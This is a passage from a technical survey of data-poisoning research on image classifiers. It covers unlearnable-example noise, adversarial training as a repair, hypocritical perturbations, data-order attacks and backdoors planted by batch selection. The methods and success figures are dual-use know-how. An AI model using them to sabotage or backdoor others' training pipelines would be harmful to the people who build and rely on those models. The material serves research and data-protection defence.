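The wide spread between targets doesn't depend on that score, and its importance for security depends on who picks the target. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting results on the hardest images, which fits the case of an attacker with one fixed goal, such as getting a particular bag through a scanner. An attacker who would accept any misclassified image can choose an easy one, so the average understates the danger from that attacker. Both cases assume that the attacker knows the training data and the network design, a worst case that Xu and colleagues chose deliberately.

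Backdoors with changed labels remain far more reliable than attacks on a single unaltered photograph. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, report that recent ones routinely succeed more than 99% of the time, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. They also report that the success rates of many of these backdoors drop sharply, often to near zero, once the owner trains the model further on clean data.

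## Can invisible noise spoil a dataset, and does adversarial training repair the damage?

A few harmful examples barely affect a large network's ordinary accuracy, so attackers who want to ruin that accuracy usually alter the whole training set. Since 2019, researchers have done this with clean-label availability attacks, which change every image slightly but keep its correct label. Usually no pixel changes by more than 8 out of 255, so a person doesn't notice the change.

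Only someone who controls a whole dataset, such as the organisation that releases it, can alter every image. They often do this to protect the data, for example to stop strangers from training on personal photographs. Papers on data protection therefore call the person who adds the noise the "defender" and the person who trains on the data the "attacker", which reverses the usual roles. The neutral words "publisher" and "trainer" avoid the confusion.

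The publisher adds noise $p_i$ to each image $x_i$ and wants a network trained on the result to do badly on clean images from the same source $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\max_{\|p_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta^*(p)}(x),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(p)\in\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+p_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over clean examples, and $\epsilon_a$ limits the noise. Solving this exactly is as infeasible as it was for targeted poisoning. The two most influential approximations both adjust the images to change the loss of a stand-in network. One raises the loss as far as possible and the other lowers it, yet surprisingly both ruin the dataset.

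### Noise that raises the loss

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, trained a network on clean data, froze its parameters $\theta_c$, and solved

$$\max_{\|p_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{\theta_c}(x_i+p_i),\,y_i\big).$$

This turns every training image into an adversarial example, which is why people call the result error-maximising noise. The method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps like the one in the fast gradient sign method and, after each step, moves any pixel beyond the limit back to it. Fowl and colleagues took 250 steps per image.

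A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 94.56% accuracy. Adding noise of at most 8 out of 255 to every training image reduced accuracy to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Half as much noise still reduced it to 40.14%. Random noise with the same limit of 8 had little effect, leaving accuracy at 90.52%, and gradient matching, adapted to spoil the dataset, only reduced accuracy to 53.67%.

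A network that scores below chance must have learned something systematically wrong. The attack makes the frozen network classify a dog as a cat by adding faint patterns that people can't see but that do help to distinguish cats from dogs. The image still has the label "dog", so a new network trained on such images learns that these cat patterns mean "dog". Clean photographs of cats contain the same patterns, so the new network classifies them as dogs.

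Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. The new network classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images without the noise, so it had learned something from the data. When the noise pushed each class towards one chosen wrong class, the new network confused exactly those pairs of classes. Finally, the researchers replaced each label with the wrong answer that the frozen network had given, so the dog with cat patterns was labelled "cat". Accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The altered images therefore contained plenty of useful information, but under the wrong labels. A trainer can't use this relabelling as a defence, because it requires the frozen network, and hence the clean data.

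The choice of wrong class mattered much more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Noise that only raised the loss lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while noise that pushed each class towards its own assigned wrong class lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the simpler attack moves most images towards a small group of classes, so its patterns do little to predict the label and the network doesn't learn them.

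### Noise that lowers the loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, a different group from the one behind MetaPoison, did the opposite:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|p_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+p_i),\,y_i\big).$$

To make error-minimising noise, the procedure trains a stand-in network for a few steps, adjusts the noise in the images to reduce the same loss further, and repeats until the network makes almost no errors. Images that contain this noise are called unlearnable examples. The noise can be different for every image or the same for all images in a class.

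Making examples easier to classify spoils them because an example changes a network only through its gradient, which shrinks along with the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a network that gives the correct class a probability $q$ has a loss of $-\ln q$, and the gradient with respect to that class's score has size $1-q$. Raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.999 therefore shrinks this gradient from 0.5 to 0.001, a factor of 500. Once the network can predict the label from the noise alone, training barely adjusts the parameters that would recognise the animal.

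A new network starts from random parameters, so it must first learn to recognize the noise. It learns quickly because the noise is a much simpler clue than the shape of a dog. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a clue that works on the training images but is absent from clean ones.

Huang and colleagues added separate noise to each image and lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93% on CIFAR-10, from 70.96% to 14.81% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and from 96.02% to 8.22% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 60.42% to 12.20%. Using one shared noise pattern per class usually did more damage, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 3.95%, but it is easier to detect. The noise also worked on other network designs, though less well on VGG-11, which kept 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with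 separate noise for each image.

Later results support the shortcut explanation, because much cruder clues have a similar effect. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, added one random pattern to each CIFAR-10 class, without optimisation, and accuracy fell from 94.62% to 10.12%. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, designed their noise with a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted pixel values. The noise took less than a minute to generate on one graphics processor, and a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images scored 12.77%. They also found that several older kinds of noise make deep networks behave more like linear ones, although they were not designed to.

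The two original papers disagree about error-maximising noise made separately for each image. Huang and colleagues reported that it does not stop a network from learning, whereas Fowl and colleagues found it more damaging than error-minimising noise (6.25% accuracy against 19.85%). The likely reason is that Huang and colleagues took 20 steps per image to make the noise and Fowl and colleagues took 250. Twenty steps may be enough to change a trained network's answer but still leave patterns too weak to dominate the training of a new one.

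### Faces, and datasets that are only partly altered

Huang and colleagues intended their noise for personal photographs and tested it on WebFace, a collection of face images. They altered every picture of 50 people and left the pictures of the other 10,525 people unchanged. They made the noise using pictures of 100 unrelated celebrities, so the 50 people would not have needed access to the rest of the dataset. The trained network recognised clean photographs of the 50 people 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. In the same test, the error-maximising noise of Fowl and colleagues reduced recognition of the 50 people to 8%.

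That network picked a name from a fixed list. In face verification, a system instead decides whether two photographs show the same person, and here the protection mostly failed. The network still verified the 50 people well, though somewhat less reliably than the others, because it had learned to compare faces from the thousands of people whose photographs were unaltered. Verification collapsed only when Huang and colleagues altered the whole collection. The standard score, which is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for guessing, then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321. A service that compares a new photograph with stored ones is doing something closer to verification, so the 16% figure overstates how much protection a single user would get.

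General accuracy recovers just as easily when some of the data is clean. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each altered image has its own error-minimising noise. The last column gives the accuracy from training on the clean images alone.

| Share of images altered | Trained on everything (%) | Trained on the clean images only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38 | 93.75 |
| 40% | 93.10 | 92.56 |
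| 60% | 91.90 | 89.77 |
| 80% | 86.85 | 84.30 |
| 100% | 19.93 | – |

Even with four images in five altered, accuracy is 86.85%. The altered images contribute little, but they don't stop the network from learning from the others. Error-maximising noise behaves similarly. With only a tenth of CIFAR-10 left clean, Fowl and colleagues measured 85.34% accuracy, slightly above the 82.30% from training on the clean tenth alone. Liu and colleagues argue that this is a basic property of unlearnable examples and not a weakness of particular methods of making them.

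Whether this counts as failure depends on what the publisher wanted. A saboteur who can alter only 1% of a web-scale dataset can't ruin a model this way, but someone who only wants to make their own photographs useless for training can roughly do so, provided all of them contain the noise. When Huang and colleagues altered only the "bird" class of CIFAR-10, the network failed on birds and learned the other nine classes normally. Fowl and colleagues also describe another use, in which a social media company adds noise to all its users' pictures to keep competitors from training on them.

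### The guarantee behind adversarial training

In adversarial training, the trainer solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon_d}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

For each image, the inner maximum finds the change $\delta_i$, no larger than the defence budget $\epsilon_d$, that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. Because the changes vary as the network learns, the network can't rely on one fixed pattern, as it can with error-maximising noise.

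Tao and colleagues showed that the same procedure limits the harm from noise already in the data. Suppose the trainer receives $\hat{x}_i=x_i+p_i$. The clean image $x_i$ is then $\hat{x}_i-p_i$. If $\|p_i\|\le\epsilon_d$, subtracting the noise is one of the changes that the inner maximum considers, so the worst case is at least as bad as the clean image:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_d}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

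Averaging over the images gives the guarantee. If adversarial training reduces the average worst-case loss on the altered images to 0.5, the average loss on the clean originals is at most 0.5, even though the trainer never had them. Tao and colleagues prove this for whole distributions of data, for any classifier and any noise within the limit.

The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the noise size $\epsilon_a$ is no larger than the defence budget $\epsilon_d$. If $\epsilon_d$ is smaller than $\epsilon_a$, the clean image may lie outside the region that the trainer searches, and the inequality may fail. If $\epsilon_d$ is much too large, the inequality holds but is of little use, because no network can keep the worst-case loss low over such a wide region. The trainer usually doesn't know $\epsilon_a$ and has to guess.

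Tao and colleagues tested six kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and $\epsilon_a=\epsilon_d=8/255$. The figures are accuracy on clean test images.

| Noise in the training images | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 85.18 |
| Error-maximising, separate for each image | 15.70 | 84.18 |
| Error-minimising, separate for each image | 61.35 | 86.74 |
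| Error-maximising, one pattern per class | 9.40 | 86.37 |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 13.58 | 83.18 |
| Random, one pattern per class | 10.12 | 84.57 |
| Attack from 2019 | 15.76 | 82.84 |

Adversarial training recovers most of the lost accuracy in every row. The error-minimising noise may do less damage in the third row because it came from an ordinary trained network, without the alternating procedure of Huang and colleagues. Training with random noise of the same size did not work as a substitute, leaving accuracy at 17.32% for the first kind of error-maximising noise.

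In the first row, adversarial training on clean data gives 85.18% accuracy, more than nine points below ordinary training. A trainer who uses it as a precaution therefore loses accuracy even when nobody has tampered with the data. The drop can be much larger on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on clean ImageNet falls from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training.

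*Better Safe Than Sorry* uses a simplified model to explain both the repair and its drawback. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature whose average is $y$, and $d$ weak features whose average is only $sy$. Every feature varies randomly with standard deviation 1. The best classifier multiplies each weak feature by $s$, adds the results to the strong feature, and predicts the sign of the sum. With $s=0.01$ and $d=30{,}000$, each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but together they raise accuracy from the 84.1% that the strong feature would give by itself to 97.7%.

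If the publisher shifts every feature by up to 0.02, the strong feature barely changes, but the average of each weak one can move from $0.01y$ to $-0.01y$. Ordinary training then gives the weak features negative weights, and accuracy on clean data falls to 15.9%. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 assumes that an opponent can shift any feature by 0.02 in the harmful direction. Such a shift would reverse the sign of a feature whose average is only 0.01 from zero, so training sets the weights of the weak features to zero and the classifier relies on the strong one. Accuracy recovers to 84.1% but not to 97.7%, because the classifier no longer uses the weak features, which were useful despite being easy to reverse.

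This model explains error-maximising noise better than error-minimising noise. If the publisher strengthens the weak features to $0.03y$ instead, the classifier relies on them too much, but its accuracy on clean data falls only to about 97.1%. The model has no equivalent of a network that stops learning because a shortcut has already reduced its loss to almost nothing.

### Noise built to survive adversarial training

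Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, noticed that adversarial training defeats error-minimising noise by raising the loss again. The noise brings the loss on an image close to zero, but the worst nearby version of that image still has a high loss, so the network still has something to learn. They therefore chose noise that keeps even the worst nearby version easy:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|p_i\|\le\epsilon_a}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+p_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

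Here $\rho$ is the defence budget that the publisher expects. The innermost maximum simulates the trainer's adversarial perturbations, and the noise $p_i$ has to keep the loss low despite them. The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and noise of at most 8 out of 255. The robust noise in the last column was made with $\rho=4$, and all budgets are in units of 1/255.

| Defence budget | Clean data (%) | Error-minimising (%) | Error-maximising (%) | Robust error-minimising (%) |
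|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 27.09 |
| 1 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 28.21 |
| 2 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 30.69 |
| 3 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 35.80 |
| 4 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 48.16 |

The guarantee is conservative for the older kinds of noise. It requires a defence budget of 8, but a budget of 4 recovers almost all the lost accuracy, and a budget of 1 defeats the error-maximising noise. A trainer can therefore often use a smaller budget and avoid most of the accuracy loss that a large one causes.

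The robust noise keeps accuracy down to 48.16% even with a defence budget of 4, and to 27.10% on CIFAR-100, where clean data gives 64.50%. This is consistent with Tao and colleagues, because every budget in the table is smaller than the noise. Fu and colleagues derive the same limit from the publisher's side. If the noise is no larger than the trainer's budget ($\epsilon_a\le\rho$), the trainer's search includes the original image, so no noise can bring the worst-case loss below the loss on the clean data. To resist a trainer with a larger budget, the publisher needs larger noise, which eventually becomes visible.

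The method has other weak points. The noise only resisted adversarial training when Fu and colleagues averaged over random crops and similar changes while making it. Without that step, accuracy with a defence budget of 4 rose from 48.16% to 89.41%. On DenseNet-121, another network design, the noise hardly worked (81.48%, against 83.27% on clean data). It was also less effective when only part of the dataset was altered. With 80% of CIFAR-10 altered and a defence budget of 4, the network reached 88.09%, well above the 79.41% from training on the clean 20% alone, so it was still learning from the altered images. Making the noise is also slow, taking over 15 hours on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 according to Liu and colleagues.

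### Hypocritical perturbations

All the results so far measure accuracy on clean images. But people normally use adversarial training to obtain robust accuracy, and noise in the training data can attack that directly. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, call this a stability attack. The publisher's goal is the same as before, except that the loss is now the worst case around each test image:

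$$\max_{\|p_i\|\le\epsilon_a}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta^*(p)}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Their approximation is a form of error-minimising noise. They train a stand-in network, freeze it, and shift each image in the direction that makes the correct label easier for the network to predict. They call the shifts hypocritical perturbations because they look helpful. The main novelty is the stand-in, which they train adversarially for ten epochs with a small perturbation budget of 2/255. A network trained this way relies on features that survive very small changes but not larger ones, and the noise strengthens those features.

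The simplified model shows why this works. The publisher again shifts every feature by 0.02, but now towards the correct label, so the weak features average $0.03y$ and the strong one $1.02y$. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 reduces these averages, in the worst case, to $0.01y$ and $1.00y$, the same as in clean data. It therefore produces the same classifier as ordinary training on clean data, which relies partly on the brittle features. This classifier is 97.7% accurate on clean inputs, but only 15.6% accurate when an attacker shifts each feature by 0.02 at test time. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be 83.6% accurate under the same attack.

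The effect on real images is smaller but follows the same pattern. These tests used adversarial training on a ResNet-18, with the noise, defence budget and test-time changes each limited to 8 out of 255. The test-time attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, unaltered training data | Clean accuracy, altered training data | Robust accuracy, unaltered training data | Robust accuracy, altered training data |
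|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17 | 88.07 | 46.99 | 35.44 |
| SVHN | 93.95 | 96.06 | 50.50 | 35.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 | 62.22 | 24.30 | 18.74 |
| TinyImageNet | 49.34 | 55.92 | 18.54 | 12.53 |

Clean accuracy rises in every row, while robust accuracy falls by about six to fifteen points. A trainer who checks only clean accuracy would conclude that the data is unusually good. Older types of noise had no comparable effect. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 47.25% with the unlearnable examples of Huang and colleagues and 46.13% with the error-maximising noise. The newer noise also lowered robust accuracy by 12 to 14 points on five other network designs, measured with a somewhat weaker test-time attack.

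Tao and colleagues counter their own attack with a larger defence budget. In the simplified model, raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.03 is enough, because $0.03-0.03=0$ and the weak features drop out again. They prove that a budget of $2\epsilon$ is sufficient for any data and any noise of size $\epsilon$. The noise can move an image by $\epsilon$, and an opponent at test time can move the original by another $\epsilon$ in the opposite direction, so a search within $2\epsilon$ of the noisy image covers every input the opponent can produce from the original.

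In practice the best budget on CIFAR-10 was 14 out of 255, a little under the theoretical 16. It raised robust accuracy from 35.44% to 48.63%, slightly more than unaltered data gives with the usual budget of 8. Clean accuracy fell from 88.07% to 80.00%, but the fairer comparison is with the 82.17% that the trainer would have got from unaltered data, a loss of about two points. Common forms of data augmentation helped much less. The best, smoothing the images, reached 40.07% robust accuracy.

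Choosing the budget is still difficult, because each candidate requires a full adversarial training run and a trainer who doesn't suspect tampering has no reason to try values beyond the usual one. As with the other kinds of noise, the attack is weaker when only some of the images are altered. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 images were altered, robust accuracy under the weaker test-time attack was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% for fully clean data. When 80% were altered, it was 43.66%, still better than the 37.99% from training on only the clean 20%.

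### Why the usual warning sign disappears

Networks often do much better on their training data than on new data, especially in adversarial training. The difference in worst-case loss between the two is called the robust generalisation gap, and trainers commonly treat a large gap as a sign of trouble. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) offers a theory of how poisoning changes this gap.

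Their tool is stability, which has nothing to do with "stability attacks" except the name. Take a training set, swap one example for a fresh one, and train again. If the loss on the fresh example hardly depends on whether it was in the training set, the algorithm is stable. An earlier theorem says that if this difference is at most $\varepsilon$ on average, for whichever example is swapped, the expected generalisation gap is also at most $\varepsilon$. The task is then to bound the difference. For one pass through the data, their bound for deep networks has the form

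$$\text{gap}\ \le\ K\,(R\,T)^{q},\qquad 0<q<1,$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps and $R$ is the trained network's average worst-case loss on new data from the same source as the training set. $K$ collects the remaining terms, including one that grows with the defence budget. Earlier bounds had the largest possible loss in place of $R$. That number is the same for every dataset, so those bounds could not change when someone poisoned the data.

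$R$ does change, because hypocritical and error-minimising noise make images easier to classify. The worst-case loss on new images with the same kind of noise is therefore low, which shrinks the bound on the gap. Wang and colleagues tested this by poisoning both the training and the test images. On CIFAR-10, the more effective attacks produced smaller gaps. On CIFAR-100, stronger hypocritical noise narrowed the gap further while robust test accuracy fell.

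If the publisher of a dataset added noise to all of it, a trainer who sets aside part of it for testing will be testing on images with the same noise. A small gap between training and test results would then not show that the model works on clean images. Only images from an independent source would reveal the damage.

The theory is weaker than the experimental evidence. It puts an upper bound on the gap, but it doesn't prove that the gap must shrink or predict robust accuracy on clean images. The proof also requires the loss to change smoothly with the parameters and the input. The ResNet-18 in the experiments doesn't meet this condition because it uses ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Wang and colleagues describe their results as "only partial solutions".

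### Compression, greyscale and pretrained networks

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and less demanding methods can remove much of the faint noise. Liu and colleagues converted the training images to greyscale. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise then reached 89.15% accuracy, compared with 24.82% when the images were in colour and 88.84% for clean greyscale images. The conversion therefore removed the protection completely, which suggests that the noise consists largely of colour differences. Rotating the images or cutting out patches had hardly any effect.

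JPEG compression also repairs some of the damage, and most pictures on the web are compressed anyway. It saves space by discarding fine detail that people barely notice, and the noise is this kind of detail. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG compression raised accuracy by an average of 38% across four kinds of noise, including its own. In tests from *DiffUE* (2026), compression raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 11.98% to 45.22% for error-minimising noise and from 13.22% to 38.12% for the robust version by Fu and colleagues, both still far below normal accuracy. *DiffUE* also introduces a new noise, made with a generative image model instead of by adjusting pixels directly. With this noise, accuracy after compression was only 17.22%.

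The shift to fine-tuning has done more to weaken the older methods. Developers now usually start from a pretrained network, which has already learned general visual features from a large dataset, and fine-tune it on their own images. Such a network has less need of a shortcut. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. With error-minimising noise on every CIFAR-10 image, it scored 61.82%, compared with 16.42% for a network trained from scratch and 84.10% for the pretrained one on clean images. The robust noise of Fu and colleagues gave even less protection, with the pretrained network scoring 74.46%. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers one by one with random ones, accuracy fell steadily, which is good evidence that pretraining defeats the noise.

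They then designed a method for this situation, BAIT, which gives each class its own noise. It adds the noise for "truck" to an image of a bird and adjusts it until a pretrained stand-in model classifies the image as a truck. The adjustment takes into account the effect of one training step, much as MetaPoison did with two. The noise therefore has to overpower features that the network already recognises. BAIT reduced the fine-tuned network's accuracy to 14.40% on CIFAR-10 and 20.77% on CIFAR-100. It also survived ordinary JPEG compression, and accuracy was still 27.48% under heavy compression. Accuracy rose to 68.08% only at the most extreme setting, which visibly damages the pictures. Li and colleagues tested only image classification, and the noise was less effective on a different ImageNet-style task, where accuracy was 24.22% over 100 classes.

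Trainers can also use programs built specifically to remove such noise. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) tested three of them on CIFAR-10. D-VAE raised accuracy to 91.42% for images with error-minimising noise, compared with 93.29% for clean images put through the same process. For images with the paper's own noise, FUSE, accuracy after D-VAE was only 12.23%.

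Most of these papers present a new kind of noise that resists the defences that broke the previous kind. The inventors ran the tests themselves, against existing defences. A publisher is in a weaker position than these results suggest, because a trainer can keep a picture and wait for a better removal program, while nobody can change the noise in a picture after releasing it, as Huang and colleagues assume from the start.

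*DP^2-VL* (2026) reports the limits of its protection more openly than most papers. Its noise is meant to stop people from fine-tuning vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, to link private photographs to identities and affiliations. Part of the protection survived JPEG compression. A diffusion model, which adds random noise to an image and then reconstructs a clean version, removed noticeably more of the protection than compression did, and needed fairly few steps.

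## Can an attacker do harm by choosing only the order of clean data?

The attacks described so far all change images or labels. Shumailov and colleagues studied an attacker who intercepts the data on its way to the training program and chooses only which genuine, correctly labelled examples the network sees next.

### Why the order matters

As the first section explained, a batch drawn at random has the right gradient on average. In symbols, if $L_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th of $N$ equally likely batches,

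$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L_i(\theta)\big]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\nabla L_i(\theta)=\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss over the whole dataset. The errors of single batches tend to cancel out over many random draws, but an attacker who picks the batches can pick errors that don't cancel.

Most training programs shuffle the dataset and use each batch exactly once per epoch. The order of the batches still affects the result, because each gradient depends on the current parameters, which earlier updates have changed. For example, the one-parameter network from the first section could start at $\theta=1$ and train with $\eta=0.1$ on two examples, A ($x=2$, $y=3$) and B ($x=1$, $y=0$). Training on A first raises $\theta$ to 1.4, where B's gradient is 2.8, so $\theta$ ends at 1.12. Training on B first lowers $\theta$ to 0.8, where A's gradient is $-5.6$, so $\theta$ ends at 1.36.

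Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out the general form for an epoch of $N$ updates. They wrote every later gradient as its value at the starting point $\theta_1$ plus a correction for how far the parameters have moved since:

$$\theta_{N+1}=\theta_1-\eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j(\theta_1)+\eta^2\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)}_{\text{depends on the order}}+O(N^3\eta^3).$$

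The matrix $\nabla^2L_j$ describes how the gradient of batch $j$ changes as the parameters move. Only the double sum depends on the order of the batches, because it pairs each batch with just the ones before it. In the example, the first sum takes $\theta$ to 1.2 either way, and the double sum then changes it by $-0.08$ if A comes first and by $+0.16$ if B does. Because of the factor $\eta^2$, a learning rate ten times smaller would shrink the gap between the two results from 0.24 to 0.0024.

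Averaged over all possible orders, this term is mildly useful. Smith and colleagues showed that it steers training away from parameters where the batch gradients are large, which can improve accuracy on new data. Shumailov and colleagues looked for orders that make the term harmful.

The expansion is accurate only when $N\eta$ is small. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, an epoch had about 1,560 batches ($N$) and the learning rate ($\eta$) was 0.1, so $N\eta$ was about 156. So the expansion shows how order affects training, but it can't predict how much damage a bad order will do to a real network.

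### Sorting the data by difficulty

Shumailov and colleagues tried three attacks. Batch reordering changes the order of the batches but not their contents. Reshuffling moves individual examples between batches. Replacement repeats some examples and leaves others out. With reordering and reshuffling, the network still sees every example once per epoch, so counting the examples would not expose the attack.

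Calculating the order-dependent term directly would take too much computation, so the attacker sorts by loss instead, assuming that examples with large errors usually have large gradients. During the first epoch, the attacker passes the data on unchanged, keeps a copy, and trains a small surrogate model on it. From the second epoch, the attacker scores each example or batch with the surrogate and supplies the easiest first, the hardest first, or easy and hard ones alternately. The alternating order can run from the extremes towards the middle or from the middle outwards.

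The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the range across the four orders. AG News is a collection of news articles labelled by topic.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.51 | 75.56 | 90.87 |
| Reordering batches | 78.18–79.65 | 51.48–54.04 | 90.35–91.80 |
| Reshuffling examples | 26.13–31.04 | 18.00–31.38 | 56.54–89.23 |

These figures come from the best epoch of each run. For the reshuffled models, that was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only recording. The 26% to 31% on CIFAR-10 therefore came from one epoch of normal training. In almost all later epochs, accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. This explanation is harder to accept for CIFAR-100, where the reshuffled models' reported training accuracy was at least 96%, far more than one epoch would normally produce.

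Reshuffling examples between batches does more damage than reordering whole batches because it groups similar examples together. A random batch mixes easy and hard examples, so its average gradient is fairly typical, and changing the order of such batches has a limited effect. After reshuffling, whole batches are easy or hard, and the network keeps adjusting to whichever kind came last.

Shumailov and colleagues reproduced this with a two-parameter model, a straight line fitted to noisy points around $y=2x+17$. When they sorted the points by error and trained on one at a time, the parameters swung around the correct values and never settled. Using batches of four reduced the swings enough for the line to reach the correct values, while a learning rate ten times higher made the swings much larger. The weakness is therefore in the training procedure and doesn't require a large network.

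Most of the 12-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 may come from stale images rather than from reordering. In the main experiment, the attacker kept replaying the images recorded in the first epoch, with the same random crops and rotations, so the network lost the benefit of fresh data augmentation as well as the random order. When Shumailov and colleagues drew new batches and new augmentations every epoch, reordering lowered accuracy by at most 1.64 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on CIFAR-100. Replaying the recorded images in random order would settle the question, but they don't report such a run.

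Reshuffling was still destructive with fresh data, leaving CIFAR-10 accuracy between 10.55% and 35.17%, depending on the order and batch size. CIFAR-100 models trained in batches of 32 were less affected, with accuracy between 56.60% and 62.41%. Each figure comes from a single run. Shumailov and colleagues report a standard deviation between runs of 1 to 3 points for images and up to 15 for text, so the smaller differences on AG News mean little.

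An attacker may not need access to the whole training run. In another test, Shumailov and colleagues manipulated the data order only in the tenth epoch and left it random in the others. The worst order, in which every batch contained a single class, undid much of the earlier training, and the effects lasted more than 90 epochs. Sorting whole batches from easy to hard in that one epoch left accuracy about 3% lower at epoch 100.

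### Imitating a poisoned batch with genuine images

Planting a backdoor requires more precision than ruining a model. The attacker first makes a poisoned batch in private, as in BadNets, and computes its gradient. The attacker then looks for genuine images, with their correct labels, whose combined gradient is as close as possible to it:

$$\min_{X_i\subset X}\ \big\|\nabla_\theta L(\hat{X};\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(X_i;\theta)\big\|_2^2.$$

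Here $\hat{X}$ is the poisoned batch, which the network never sees, and $X_i$ is a batch chosen from the real dataset $X$. Geiping and colleagues had the same aim in gradient matching but changed pixels, whereas this attacker only selects real data.

Selection can work because a batch contributes only its average gradient to the model's update. Suppose the poisoned batch has the gradient $(3,4)$. Two genuine images with gradients $(1,5)$ and $(5,3)$ have the same average. The attack fails if the genuine gradients don't vary in the right directions. If every one of them has the form $(a,2a)$, no combination can average to $(1,1)$, and the closest possible average is $(0.6,1.2)$.

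Finding the best batch is impractical for a real dataset, so Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random batches and kept the closest match. They also filled up to 30% of each malicious batch with ordinary examples so that the network kept learning its normal task. This attack samples with replacement, so the chosen images appear more often than they should. Changing the order alone would not be enough.

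They tested it on VGG16, an image network, with CIFAR-10. For ten epochs they mixed up to 20 malicious batches into every 50,000 ordinary examples, and then trained on 80 more malicious batches, although three to five were usually enough. The two triggers were a flag-like pattern across the whole image and a set of nine white lines at the top. The table gives the percentage of triggered test images that the network put in the attacker's target class, with the standard deviation across target classes.

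| Trigger and access | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.91 ± 1.53 | 9.78 ± 1.25 | 10.00 ± 2.26 |
| Flag, attacker sees the model | 91.03 ± 12.96 | 77.10 ± 16.96 | 69.49 ± 20.66 |
| Flag, attacker uses a surrogate | 56.31 ± 19.57 | 48.75 ± 23.28 | 68.07 ± 18.55 |
| Lines, attacker sees the model | 33.93 ± 7.37 | 25.02 ± 3.78 | 21.75 ± 4.49 |
| Lines, attacker uses a surrogate | 17.55 ± 3.71 | 16.59 ± 4.80 | 16.19 ± 4.01 |
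| Ordinary backdoor with altered images | 99.65 ± 0.22 | 99.64 ± 0.21 | 99.67 ± 0.40 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. With batches of 32 and the flag trigger, it was 78.46%, against 79.60% without an attack. The backdoor was much less reliable than an ordinary one. With the lines trigger and a surrogate model, its success rate was only about six percentage points above the rate for an untouched network.

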